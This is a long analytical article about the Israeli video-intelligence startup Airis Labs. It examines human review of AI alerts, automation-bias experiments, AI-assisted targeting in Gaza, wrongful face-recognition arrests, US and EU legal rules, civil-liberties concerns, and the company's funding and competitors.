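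Even good reviewers would leave many errors in the list. If they rejected 90% of the 9,999 false alerts and kept all 95 real ones, about 1,000 false alerts would remain, and only about one approved alert in 12 would be real. Human approval would also make these alerts look more trustworthy than they are.

A second reviewer with the same success rate would cut the false alerts to about 100 and need only nine more hours, as long as the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. The benefit mostly disappears if the second reviewer can see the first one's decision and simply agrees with it. Training material from Courthouse Libraries BC, a Canadian legal library service, lists a check by a second person as the last step before a face match becomes an investigative lead.

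Agencies often buy this kind of software to get by with fewer people, which leaves fewer people to check its output. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven system to match the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If the output is the same, each of the 20 is responsible for about a hundred times as much of it. Reviewing only the highest-scoring alerts would reduce that load, but reviewers would then miss any mistakes the software made in scoring other alerts too low.

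### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, is a real problem. But recent experiments don't support the view that people approve whatever a machine recommends.

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025 and compared them with 702 young people from nine countries who had some university education and had done the same task in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, some of it wrong, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

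In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for factors such as age and practice scores. Military training may explain the difference, although the researchers say they cannot prove it. In practice rounds, the cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52%, which is about what guessing would achieve.

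Both groups also "rejected" correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion. That figure probably overstates people's distrust. It counts everyone who received correct advice and kept their first answer, apparently including those who were right from the start. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, there should be about 519 trials. Kahn and colleagues count 516, too close to that total for them to have excluded the trials where the advice matched the first answer.

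Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they were told that the source of the advice had been extensively tested, compared with 4.6% otherwise. Giving tested advice more weight is sensible if the testing was real, but an agency could also increase its analysts' reliance on a product by calling it "validated" without giving them an error rate. The experiment did not test omission errors.

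A larger study used a close replica of a real AI targeting system. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if it would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference, Shereshevsky wrote in his Carnegie Endowment essay, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). The researchers found no automation bias, though he warned that this was a single study with clear limitations.

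This comparison between two sources of information shows that military personnel trusted a human officer more, but not how often they would notice a wrong recommendation. The participants also knew that no real strike would follow. The Australian Army Research Centre likewise warns against assuming that people always follow the machine. Its researchers ran experiments with realistic simulations of lethal-force decisions and concluded that people may give an AI tool's data no weight.

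Experiments on faces are closer to what police reviewers do. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, asked 801 untrained people to judge pairs of faces. Most pairs showed two different people whom a commercial algorithm had rated similar enough to match. The researchers chose the hardest pairs at three levels of strictness, using clear, passport-style photos. Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches at the loosest level and 21% at the strictest.

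A strict setting eliminates the easy errors and leaves only pairs of people who look very much alike, so an agency that makes its algorithm stricter should expect its reviewers to catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes. The strict setting is still safer because fewer false matches get through overall. In a million comparisons between strangers, about 900 false matches would fall within the study's loosest range and nine within its strictest. At the measured rates, reviewers would let through about 77 of the 900 and two of the nine.

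Reviewers' error rates also varied nearly twofold depending on which of four similarly accurate algorithms they used. A buyer should therefore test the software and the reviewers together. Reviewers recognized only 67% of the true matches, so human review can discard correct results as well as wrong ones.

Edakoth and colleagues did not show reviewers the algorithm's verdict, so they measured skill rather than automation bias. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) tested the effect of showing people this kind of information. In one task, 149 members of the public compared a robbery suspect's face with three candidates, whose "confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84 were randomly assigned. On a seven-point scale of similarity, participants rated the face with the top score 4.21 on average and the face with the lowest score 3.20.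 Almost three-quarters of the participants picked one of the three as the robber, although all three were presumably innocent.

In the other task, the researchers replaced the scores with random background details. Participants most often chose the candidate who supposedly had convictions for similar crimes. Any system that shows a person's history next to a possible match could bias reviewers in the same way. But the participants were not trained examiners, and only 14% of them passed the attention check that the researchers had planned to use. The paper also cites an earlier experiment with professional fingerprint examiners. When researchers shuffled the search results, the examiners more often declared a match with whichever print was at the top.

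Mueller (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, found that participants who saw only the software's verdict leaned toward "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. Those who saw its similarity score were equally accurate and did not shift in that way. This seems to conflict with the robbery experiment, but the scores there were random, while Mueller's came from a system that was right every time. A score therefore probably helps reviewers only if it is reliable.

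These results favor having analysts watch the footage and record a judgment before they see the software's answer. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews research from medicine, law and public administration, and Kahn and colleagues cite it as evidence that the best countermeasures make people verify an output independently. Oracle's phrase "quickly validate" suggests that Airis shows its answer first, which is faster but may incline the analyst to agree.

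### Target lists in Gaza

Reports on Israeli targeting in Gaza and on wrongful arrests in the United States show how cursory human review can be. The reports and court papers cited here do not link Airis to either. Airis has not said how its product identifies people, although one of its job ads mentions face recognition.

The Israeli systems are Lavender, which marked people as suspected militants, and the Gospel, which recommended buildings and other structures as targets. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians*, +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that the military had used Lavender to select more than 30,000 targets with minimal human input, and that personnel had ignored a 10% false positive rate. *Black Box Warfare*, in a passage quoted by a reader on Schneier's site, puts the number of targets above 37,000 and mentions reports that many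 operators approved a suggestion in as little as 20 seconds.

An error rate of one in ten would mean that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were there by mistake. In 20 seconds, an operator might notice an obvious mix-up but could not reexamine the intelligence behind the recommendation.

The army disputed this account. In a statement that The Guardian published in April 2024, it denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. An article in *JUSTICE*, the journal of an international association of Jewish lawyers, gives the army's principle that "only a military commander can make the final decision" to use force. AFCEA quotes the legal scholar Mimran, who similarly defends the Gospel as a decision-support tool whose recommendations commanders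 may disregard.

Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they attribute how Lavender was used to the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, people made the important decision when they set the threshold, and that one choice affected thousands of cases. The principle that a commander decides is compatible with both accounts, because it doesn't specify how much time or evidence the commander needs.

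Even careful review would not solve the problem of scale. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. The laws of war don't require armies to attack lawful targets, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike them all. He argues that AI removes this limit and could greatly increase destruction without a single illegal strike. He presents the argument as theoretical and acknowledges that armies in a bitter urban war might cause similar destruction without AI.

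### Arrests after a face match

American police have wrongly arrested more than a dozen people in recent years in cases linked to face recognition, CBS News reported in *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. In July 2025, US marshals arrested a Tennessee woman named Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. She alleges that police relied on a face recognition match without corroborating evidence, McConvey (2026) reported in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*.

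The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that evidence against the face match was already available in a Florida case. Police suspected a man named Dillon over an incident at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, hundreds of kilometers from his home in Fort Myers. According to the complaint, their warrant application left out the poor quality of the image they had searched with and license plate records indicating that his vehicles had not been in the county around that time. These allegations show how a common index could help by putting the plate records next to the face match, provided that someone programs it to look for evidence against a match as well as for it.

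Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, investigated another arrest in Jacksonville and blamed both faulty use of face recognition and weak detective work. In these cases, the software typically suggests the wrong person, and the police then don't do the investigation that should expose the mistake.

Written rules have not always prevented this. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud. According to his lawsuit, the department allowed face matches only as leads. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026, a federal judge let the suit proceed and wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The ruling doesn't settle the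 facts, but it exposes a detective to personal liability, which may influence other officers more than a department policy.

Under a similar rule in a statewide policy template from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), face recognition alone doesn't establish probable cause for an arrest or a search warrant. Police guidelines quoted in *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) call the human review of candidates "arguably the most important" step. The paper found little earlier research on how well people do this with low-resolution faces, which are common in security footage.

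### One clip under three sets of rules

Suppose a phone contains a two-minute video of an explosion, with several bystanders in view. American soldiers might take the phone from a foreign fighter abroad, local police might seize it during an arrest, or customs officers might find it on a traveler at an airport. The software could process the clip the same way in each case, but different rules would apply.

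| Holder of the clip | US rules for searching the phone | US federal rules on AI use | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | No warrant for a foreigner's phone abroad | Exempt when used as a national security system | Exempt if the system's use is exclusively military |
| Local police | Usually a warrant | Don't apply | Applies |
| Border agency | Generally no warrant, but agency policy limits copying | Apply, except to national security systems | Applies |

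#### Seized phones and public posts in the United States

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches and requires probable cause for a warrant. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not protect a foreigner's property in Mexico. Soldiers can therefore usually search a captured fighter's phone abroad without a judge's approval. The laws of war govern how they may use what they find, and intelligence rules restrict how agencies collect and keep information about Americans.

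In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search a phone seized during an arrest, except in emergencies. The warrant has to describe what they are looking for. A warrant to search for evidence of the explosion therefore doesn't clearly allow police to keep every video from the phone in an index and search that index next year for evidence of an unrelated crime.

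Courts have traditionally allowed searches at the border without a warrant, although they disagree about how far that applies to phones. A 2018 Customs and Border Protection policy lets officers scroll through a phone by hand without suspicion. Officers need a supervisor's approval, and either reasonable suspicion of a violation or a national security concern, to connect equipment that copies or analyzes the phone's contents. Loading the phone's videos into a system like Airis would almost certainly fall under the stricter rule.

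If the owner had posted the video publicly, all three agencies could generally watch it without a warrant. The law is less clear about collecting many such clips. The Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police usually need a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location records, because together they reveal so much about a person's life. In 2021, a federal appeals court applied that reasoning to aerial photographs of much of Baltimore that let police trace people's movements. Neither case concerned videos people had published themselves, so a court might treat an archive of public posts differently. Luckett (2025), in the University of Cincinnati Law Review, also had to rely on older cases to discuss how the Fourth Amendment limits face recognition.

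#### Federal rules on AI

The main rules for civilian federal agencies are in M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, train the operators and provide human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also give people affected by a decision a way to challenge it.

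An agency could argue that software that only supplies leads is never the "principal basis" for a decision. That argument is weaker for face recognition in public places, because the memorandum presumes that some uses of biometric identification there are high-impact. The rules don't cover national security systems or bind city or state police, so of the three agencies holding the clip, they would mainly affect customs.

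The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But it applies to weapon systems, and software that only describes video is not a weapon, even if a commander later uses the description to choose a target.

#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The word "exclusively" matters to a company that sells to both armies and police forces. If an army lent its system to the police for even a few days after a terrorist attack, the Act would apply to the police's use of it.

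Since February 2025, the Act has banned untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras to build face recognition databases. It also bans police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, except to search for certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. If Airis's live feed recognized faces, European police could use that function only within these limits.

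Police may still use biometric identification on recorded footage, which is closer to Airis's investigation tool, but the Act classifies it as high-risk. Its rules for such systems address several problems in the American arrests. People overseeing a system must be able to recognize automation bias. Two trained people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can exempt police and border agencies if the rule would be disproportionate. Police searching recordings for a particular suspect must request authorization within 48 hours, unless they are first identifying a suspect from objective facts.

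These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses such as police and border biometrics, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as machinery. In the meantime, EU data protection law allows police to process biometric data only when strictly necessary.

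The rules depend on who holds a clip and for what purpose, so a clip that one agency obtained lawfully may be off-limits to another. An index that combines sources has to record the legal basis for each clip, who may search it and when it must be deleted. Deletion has to include transcripts, embeddings and links to other records, or the system will still contain most of the information the agency is no longer allowed to keep. Neither Oracle nor Airis has explained how the platform handles these requirements.

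### Rescue, evidence and bystanders

Disaster response is one of the best arguments for these tools. After an earthquake, people trapped under buildings may have only hours to live, and civilian video could help crews reach them sooner. But the worst-hit districts may have no power or phone service, so a map based on posts could send crews to the wrong places. That is a good reason to combine the posts with emergency calls and drone flights rather than ignore them. Software can find collapsed buildings without identifying people, so an agency could switch off identification.

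The same technology can help prove atrocities. Witnesses and perpetrators record far more than investigators can watch, and social media platforms may delete the clips. Software that finds three recordings of the same killing can help establish where and when it happened. The objection is that whoever controls the index decides what to search for. An intelligence agency has little reason to look for evidence against its own forces or allies, and a defense lawyer may never learn about a clip that would have helped the accused. Supporters can answer that a court would examine the original recording rather than the AI's description. This largely resolves doubts about whether a clip is authentic, but it doesn't help the accused find footage the agency has not disclosed.

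Software could also reduce analysts' exposure to violent footage. Watching killings for weeks can cause lasting psychological harm, and a system that groups duplicate clips or finds the relevant ten seconds reduces how much analysts have to watch. But people still have to review the clips the software flags, which may be the most violent ones. Analysts could end up watching one attack after another, without the hours of empty streets that used to separate them. Agencies can limit the harm by muting the sound, blurring injuries until an analyst needs to see them, and rotating staff, but these measures slow the review.

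Civil-liberties advocates worry most about bystanders. Most people in street footage have done nothing of interest to the government, and in the past they were hard to find because nobody had time to watch all the footage. A searchable index removes that protection and could show who attended a protest, visited a clinic or met a journalist, even in recordings made before anyone suspected them.

Supporters reply that searching for one blue van is less intrusive than having officers watch everyone on the street, and that the system can log every query. A single search is less intrusive, but embeddings also let an analyst go back to video collected to find vans and search it for people carrying a certain flag. Query logs will deter this only if someone outside the investigating team reads them.

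The other civil-liberties objection concerns the move from war to policing. Airis presents its wartime origins as an advantage, and CTech reports that the company also works with law enforcement and customs agencies. In the days after October 7, missing a hostage or an attacker could have cost lives, so it made sense to accept many false alarms. A police force investigating a burglary should accept far fewer, because each false alarm could lead to the arrest of an innocent person.

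A vendor can reasonably point out that the threshold is adjustable and that police who search video by hand also make mistakes and miss evidence. The right threshold depends on the footage, the reviewers and the harm a mistake would cause, so a police force would have to measure the software's error rates again instead of relying on its record in war. The force would also need to tell defendants when the software had contributed to their arrest, because in several of the American cases the person jailed over a false match was the one who finally proved it wrong.

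## Customers, competitors and the case for investing

Airis has not named any of the agencies that would have to apply such safeguards. Its announcement in Globes describes the platform as "operational in government organizations worldwide". CTech reports that several such organizations have deployed it, but doesn't name the law enforcement and customs agencies Airis works with, their countries or the US Army technology program the company takes part in.

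These descriptions don't show who pays. An agency can deploy software in a free trial, and a company can work with a customs service for months before signing a contract. Web searches turn up no report of a contract award to Airis and no newly named customer since the launch in May 2026. The Pentagon announces most unclassified contracts worth $7.5 million or more, so a large unclassified award would probably have attracted attention. A smaller one could go unnoticed in a federal spending database, and a classified contract or a subcontract under a bigger supplier might not appear there.

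### Secrecy about customers and revenue

The Next Web reported that Airis had not disclosed several things readers normally ask about such a company, including its paying agencies and annual revenue. There are ordinary reasons for both omissions. Naming the software an agency uses reveals something about what the agency can find. Smugglers who knew that customs officers could match vehicles across seized phones, for example, might stop filming their vehicles. Intelligence services often forbid suppliers to mention them, and some governments may not want to advertise a purchase from an Israeli defense company. Much of the information about Palantir's pricing and military work is reportedly classified (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*), even though Palantir is far larger and has to publish its accounts.

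Private companies also rarely have to publish revenue. Nick Noone, a co-founder of the American police-software company Peregrine, declined to give a revenue figure in *The AI company powering public safety operations for the 2026 World Cup* (Lazarus, 2026).

Secrecy is a weaker excuse for police work and unclassified Army programs. Noone disclosed that Peregrine serves more than 400 agencies and organizations, and residents have opposed its contracts at city council meetings, so those purchases were not secret. The day after Airis's launch, the Texas AI company Striveworks (2026) named the Army program it works in, the base where soldiers first used its software and a $70 million agreement with the Pentagon. Airis could publish its number of paying customers, or the share that renew their contracts, without identifying anyone. The renewal rate would be especially useful, because an agency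 that renews already knows how the product performs in its own work.

### From a pilot to a budgeted program

The unnamed Army program could be worth very little or a great deal, depending on how far Airis has progressed in it. A new supplier to the US military usually goes through four stages, which can overlap.

| Stage | What the company gains | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prize or pilot | A little money and a chance to show the product to soldiers | Any commitment to buy |
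| Prototype agreement | Money to adapt and test the product for a military user | Money for wide use |
| Security accreditation | Permission to run on a particular network with real data | A budget to pay for it |
| Budgeted program | Planned funding, usually for several years | A guarantee, since Congress votes on the money every year |

FUZE, an Army program that began in September 2025, is a good example of early funding, though nothing links it to Airis. According to Aumendo (2026), it combines four older programs and expects to invest $750 million a year. One of the four, xTech, holds competitions. In a recent one, four winners shared $2.5 million and were nominated for a marketplace where the Army can award follow-on contracts without another competition. A second gives small businesses research money without taking shares in them. The U.S. Army (2022) described awards of this type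 worth up to $1.7 million over 18 months. The other two pay for testing prototypes under realistic conditions and for preparing factories, which matters little to a software company.

Matthew Willis, who directs FUZE, described its approach in GovCIO Media & Research's *Army’s FUZE Program Speeds Path to Fielding Emerging Tech*. The Army makes many small investments, expands the ones that work and drops the others. It chose eight companies at a pitch competition in October and had them in an exercise in Hawaii 20 days later. About 75 days after the pitch, a handful of their products were moving toward wider use. A place in such a program therefore shows that the Army thinks a product deserves a small investment, though it expects some of those investments to fail.

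Airis may not qualify for the small-business awards, which are one kind of early funding. They go to companies based in the US, and eligibility also depends on who owns the company. Airis has an office near Washington, but the company in the registry is Israeli.

The Pentagon often uses an "other transaction" agreement for prototypes, a flexible contract that avoids many of the usual purchasing rules. If companies competed for the agreement and the prototype succeeds, the winner can receive a production contract without competing again. Aumendo, an Army acquisition officer, warns that buying quickly can leave the service with products that don't work together and are expensive to maintain.

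Accreditation can delay a startup because an agency normally grants an authority to operate only for a system it wants to use. The startup therefore needs a customer willing to go through the process before that customer can use the product on real data. Airis was still seeking some approvals in the spring of 2026.

Many products fail between building a prototype and getting into the budget, a gap known in the industry as the "valley of death". The Pentagon plans its spending so far ahead that a pilot that succeeds in December 2026 is too late for the fiscal 2027 budget request, and fiscal 2028 doesn't begin until October 2027. Until then, the unit that liked the product has to find money elsewhere.

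Project Maven began in 2017 and took much longer than one budget cycle, even with strong support from senior officials. Five years later, an official blamed Congress for delaying its move to a permanent home (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). A five-year contract in 2024 extended the software to thousands of users at five military commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The order to make it a "program of record", the Pentagon's term for a formal budgeted program, came only in March 2026, when Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg gave officials until the end of September to do so.

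Companies that reach the final phase of the small-business program can earn far more than any prize. The U.S. Army's *Army Awards Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) Phase 3 $248.5M IDIQ* (2026) announced a ten-year contract under that phase with Sagetech Avionics for aircraft transponders, worth up to $248.5 million. That ceiling is about 146 times the largest early award in the 2022 announcement, though the Army can order less.

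### What Oracle membership provides

Airis belongs to the Oracle Defense Ecosystem, a business partnership, not a government contract. Oracle launched the group in June 2025 with ten members, and companies apply to join (Oracle, 2025). Members get help from Oracle's sales staff, a place in its online marketplace, advice on military purchasing, and tools for meeting the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules. They can also build on Palantir's software. Oracle's *Mission-First Sovereign Cloud* also lists startup credits and preferred prices for cloud computing, which should be useful to a company that processes video.

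Access to Oracle's secure offices may be worth even more. Staff can discuss and handle highly classified material only in specially approved rooms, and a company of 50 people would struggle to build and maintain its own. Membership removes some of the obstacles to turning a pilot into a contract, but an agency still has to want the product and find the money.

Oracle earns money when agencies run members' software on its cloud, so it has good reason to admit many companies. It added a third group of ten in June (Oracle, 2026). In the same announcement, Oracle reported that software from one member, Whitespace, ran on Oracle's portable computers for classified work during a Royal Navy operation. Oracle has not published how many members have won government contracts with its help. It also has no obvious reason to favor Airis over other members, one of which sells a very similar product.

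### What the competitors sell

That member is Reka. According to Oracle, its product, Reka Vision, searches large video archives in ordinary language, follows people and objects across cameras, writes summaries and sends alerts. Most of that could also describe Airis. The clearest difference is in the sources, because Oracle focuses on Reka's use with security cameras, body cameras and military sensors and doesn't mention seized phones or public posts. An agency that mainly wants to search its own cameras could reasonably consider both products.

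Reka also has a named customer, the police department of Orange Village, Ohio. Oracle reports that the department resolved cases 65% faster after deploying the software and that crime fell by 42%. But Orange Village has only a few thousand residents, so a few dozen fewer incidents could produce a large percentage drop, and Oracle gives no time period or comparison with neighboring towns. Still, a prospective buyer can ask the department about its results, while Airis's launch material gives buyers no customer to contact.

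Palantir is a much larger competitor. Its Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, combines intelligence from many sources for commanders and speeds up target selection. A Pentagon official told a conference that the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the start of the US military operation against Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The contract has a ceiling of more than $1 billion. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes over $1.5 billion more to expand access, according to Vincent. Harper, writing eight days before the deadline for making Maven a program of record, doesn't mention whether officials had done so.

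Airis covers a smaller task, turning mixed footage into records, and its software can connect to Palantir's Foundry. An agency could therefore use Airis to process video and Palantir to combine the results with its other data. But the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had already replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Officials who want fewer programs may prefer to have Palantir add better video search. If Palantir included Airis as a component instead, Airis would gain users but depend on a larger rival to reach them.

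| Company | Main product | Overlap with Airis | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir | Software that combines many kinds of data, including Maven | Linking footage to other intelligence | Much broader, with an established place in US military spending |
| Reka | Video search, summaries and alerts | Most of the search functions | Oracle describes it mainly as a tool for agencies' own cameras and sensors |
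| Peregrine | Search across a public agency's existing data | One search for investigators | Mostly records, such as police reports and emergency calls |
| Lumana | AI for security cameras | Finding events in camera footage | Camera security, without the intelligence focus |
| Anduril | Drones, other weapons and command software | Recognizing objects in sensor data | Controls military equipment |
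| Helsing | Battlefield AI and strike drones | Recognizing objects in sensor data | European, and also makes weapons |

Peregrine overlaps with Airis most in police investigations. Its software connects police records, emergency calls, permits and sensor feeds, and lets supervisors see who searched for what and why. It doesn't use face recognition, and Noone presents that as a safeguard. A police department might use Airis to find a van in phone footage and Peregrine to look up earlier reports about its owner. If the department can afford only one, Peregrine has the advantage of covering cases with no video.

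Lumana is closer to ordinary video analytics. Axios describes it as an AI video security company and reports that it raised $40 million in its Series A. Airis can also watch a location and raise alerts, so the two could compete to monitor a city's street cameras. Lumana would be a less obvious choice for an intelligence agency that needs to analyze video from many seized phones.

Anduril and Helsing overlap with Airis in software that recognizes vehicles, people or weapons in military video. Anduril's main software, Lattice, is a command-and-control platform (Oracle, 2024) that helps troops coordinate equipment and respond to what sensors detect. Anduril also works with Palantir on TITAN, the Army's mobile station for processing intelligence from satellites, aircraft and ground sensors. The two companies received $192 million in orders for eight of these stations, according to DefenseScoop's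 *Army's TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award* (2026). Helsing, a German company, develops software for combat aircraft and drones. Neither Anduril nor Helsing is known for helping police search a suspect's phone or for checking where a bystander filmed a TikTok clip.

The Next Web also names Scale AI, an American company that prepares training data for AI models, and two Israeli startups, BlueGreen Vision and ION-X. It says they compete on "overlapping ground" but doesn't describe the Israeli firms' products, so it is hard to tell how often Airis would bid against them.

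### The $60 million in scale

Airis's $60 million looks larger than the amounts some of its peers have raised because it is a three-year total, while other companies usually announce a single round.

| Company or group | Amount | What the amount counts |
|---|---|---|
| Airis Labs | $60 million | All funding since 2023, including a $31 million round |
| Aitan | $41 million | One round; the company has raised $54 million in equity altogether |
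| Peregrine | $250 million | One round, part of which lets employees sell shares |
| Startups working with Israel's Defense Ministry | Nearly $3 billion | Money they raised in the first half of 2026 |
| Israeli defense-tech and dual-use companies | About $2.5 billion | Almost 30% of the $8.4 billion of private investment in Israeli technology in the same half-year |

Aitan left stealth in September 2026 (Demarest, 2026, *Aitan, battle-tested by IDF, raises $41 million*). It sells designs for robotic weapons and networks for controlling them, so it competes with Airis for investors more than for customers. Airis has raised slightly more in total, but Aitan's latest round was about a third larger than Airis's. Peregrine's round was eight times the size of Airis's Series B and valued the company at $6.8 billion, up from $2.5 billion 15 months earlier. Peregrine's investors were paying for hundreds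 of existing customers, so its valuation is a poor guide to what Airis is worth.

Both Israeli totals come from The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli defense-tech startup ASIO Technologies raises $15 million*. They count different but overlapping groups, so adding them would count some money twice. The $31 million is about 1% of either total, whether or not the totals include Airis.

Despite that small share, Airis is a sizable investment for the sector. About 800 startups are filling direct orders for the ministry, and an equal split of the nearly $3 billion would have given each less than $4 million. The $15 million for ASIO, which makes navigation and battlefield-awareness systems, was half the Airis round, even though Israeli troops had used its products for nearly a decade and it was already profitable. Investors gave Airis more money with less public evidence of sales, presumably because software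 that can be sold to armies, police and customs services could grow faster.

### Three premises of the investment

TLV Partners' case for Airis is that one day of video from a single incident can exceed what an intelligence agency can analyze, and that there will never be enough analysts to do the work by hand. Together, TLV's argument and the company's own statements suggest that footage will keep growing faster than the number of analysts, that Airis has field experience others cannot easily copy, and that American agencies will pay for its technology.

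The safest premise is that people record video faster than governments can hire analysts to review it, since billions of people carry cameras. But much of this video is copies and empty streets, so more of it doesn't necessarily mean more useful video. The growth also doesn't favor Airis over Reka or Palantir, which can make the same sales pitch. Axios cites a forecast that the market for AI video surveillance will more than double to $14.6 billion in four years, but that figure covers camera security worldwide and gives little idea of what agencies will spend on searching phones and public posts.

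Field experience gives a company an advantage over competitors that have only worked with clean test footage. Eyal Waldman, the Airis board member, told The Jerusalem Post that this knowledge is very difficult to build afterward. Customers care about it too. Udi Oster, a co-founder of Aitan, said many countries "look for battle-tested systems" and distrust those that have never been in combat.

But Oster was describing the appeal of his own company. Aitan advertises hundreds of thousands of hours of operation alongside the Israeli military, and ASIO also promotes its products as combat-proven. Wartime use therefore gives an Israeli startup an advantage over an untested American one, but much less of an advantage over other Israeli suppliers. Palantir is also learning from a current war, with more than 100,000 users who can report problems. And a few dozen employees hold much of the knowledge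 Airis gained in 2023, so a richer competitor could try to hire them.

Plenty of evidence shows that American agencies will buy AI for intelligence work, but much of it concerns Palantir. In an August 2026 memo, Feinberg directed officials to provide up to $243.9 million for further Palantir services through March 2027, Vincent reported. That is about four times what Airis has raised in its history. Airis can benefit from budgets of this size only if Palantir leaves part of the work undone.

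Foreign ownership is another obstacle, because a company that needs access to classified US information generally has to limit its foreign owners' control, often by putting Americans with security clearances on the board of its US business. Airis's American investors and Washington office may make this easier, but the company has not said whether it has such an arrangement. Foreign ownership is less of an obstacle when selling to local police, but those sales draw public opposition. Residents have objected to Peregrine partly because of its founders' links to Palantir, and Airis has similar links and an interest in face recognition.

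Startups can run out of money while they wait for a Pentagon budget. If each of Airis's roughly 100 employees cost $200,000 a year, including offices and computing, the company would spend $20 million annually. Without revenue, the new $31 million would then last about 18 months, not much longer than the budget wait. Airis probably needs steady sales in Israel and elsewhere to support its American expansion.

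### Specialist software and cheaper general models

The greatest long-term risk may come from general AI models, which many companies can buy and which keep getting better and cheaper. Even if Friedman is right to criticize competitors for relying on generic models today, that criticism may no longer hold in two years.

The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research by the nonprofit Epoch AI. In one example, the price of scoring 75% on a difficult science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to a few hundredths of a cent in less than 18 months. The full study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, so it gives no direct measure for video.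 TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) adds that the study didn't measure the average price of AI, which can fall more slowly if customers keep choosing the newest models.

Suppose analyzing an hour of video at a certain quality costs $10 today, so an archive of 100,000 hours costs $1 million. At Epoch's rate, the same work would cost about $77,000 after one year and $6,000 after two. Because Airis's product combines existing models, its bills would fall, but so would its competitors', and at those prices an agency with a few good engineers might decide to build its own search tool.

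General models have also beaten academic specialist systems at working out where photos were taken, and have come close to specialist trackers over short periods. SiliconANGLE notes that models for text, video and sound often share the same basic transformer design. A specialist's lead therefore has to come from its training data or the software around the model.

Private data is the more obvious source of such a lead, since Google and OpenAI may never see the operational footage that Airis learns from. But Airis's customers may not let it use one country's material to improve the product for another. A customer could also invite a competitor to train on the same archive. The shortage of secure computing currently protects companies that already have working models. Harper reported that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said the department cannot use commercial data centers to train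 a model on classified data, and that the specialized facilities it needs are very expensive. If the Pentagon builds the government-owned data centers it has proposed, more companies could train models there.

Accreditation also gives Airis more time before competitors catch up, because new general models reach air-gapped networks late, though the process delays Airis's own updates too. Large cloud companies can afford accreditation, and Oracle's program makes it easier for every member. Approval therefore protects Airis more from new startups than from Google or Palantir.

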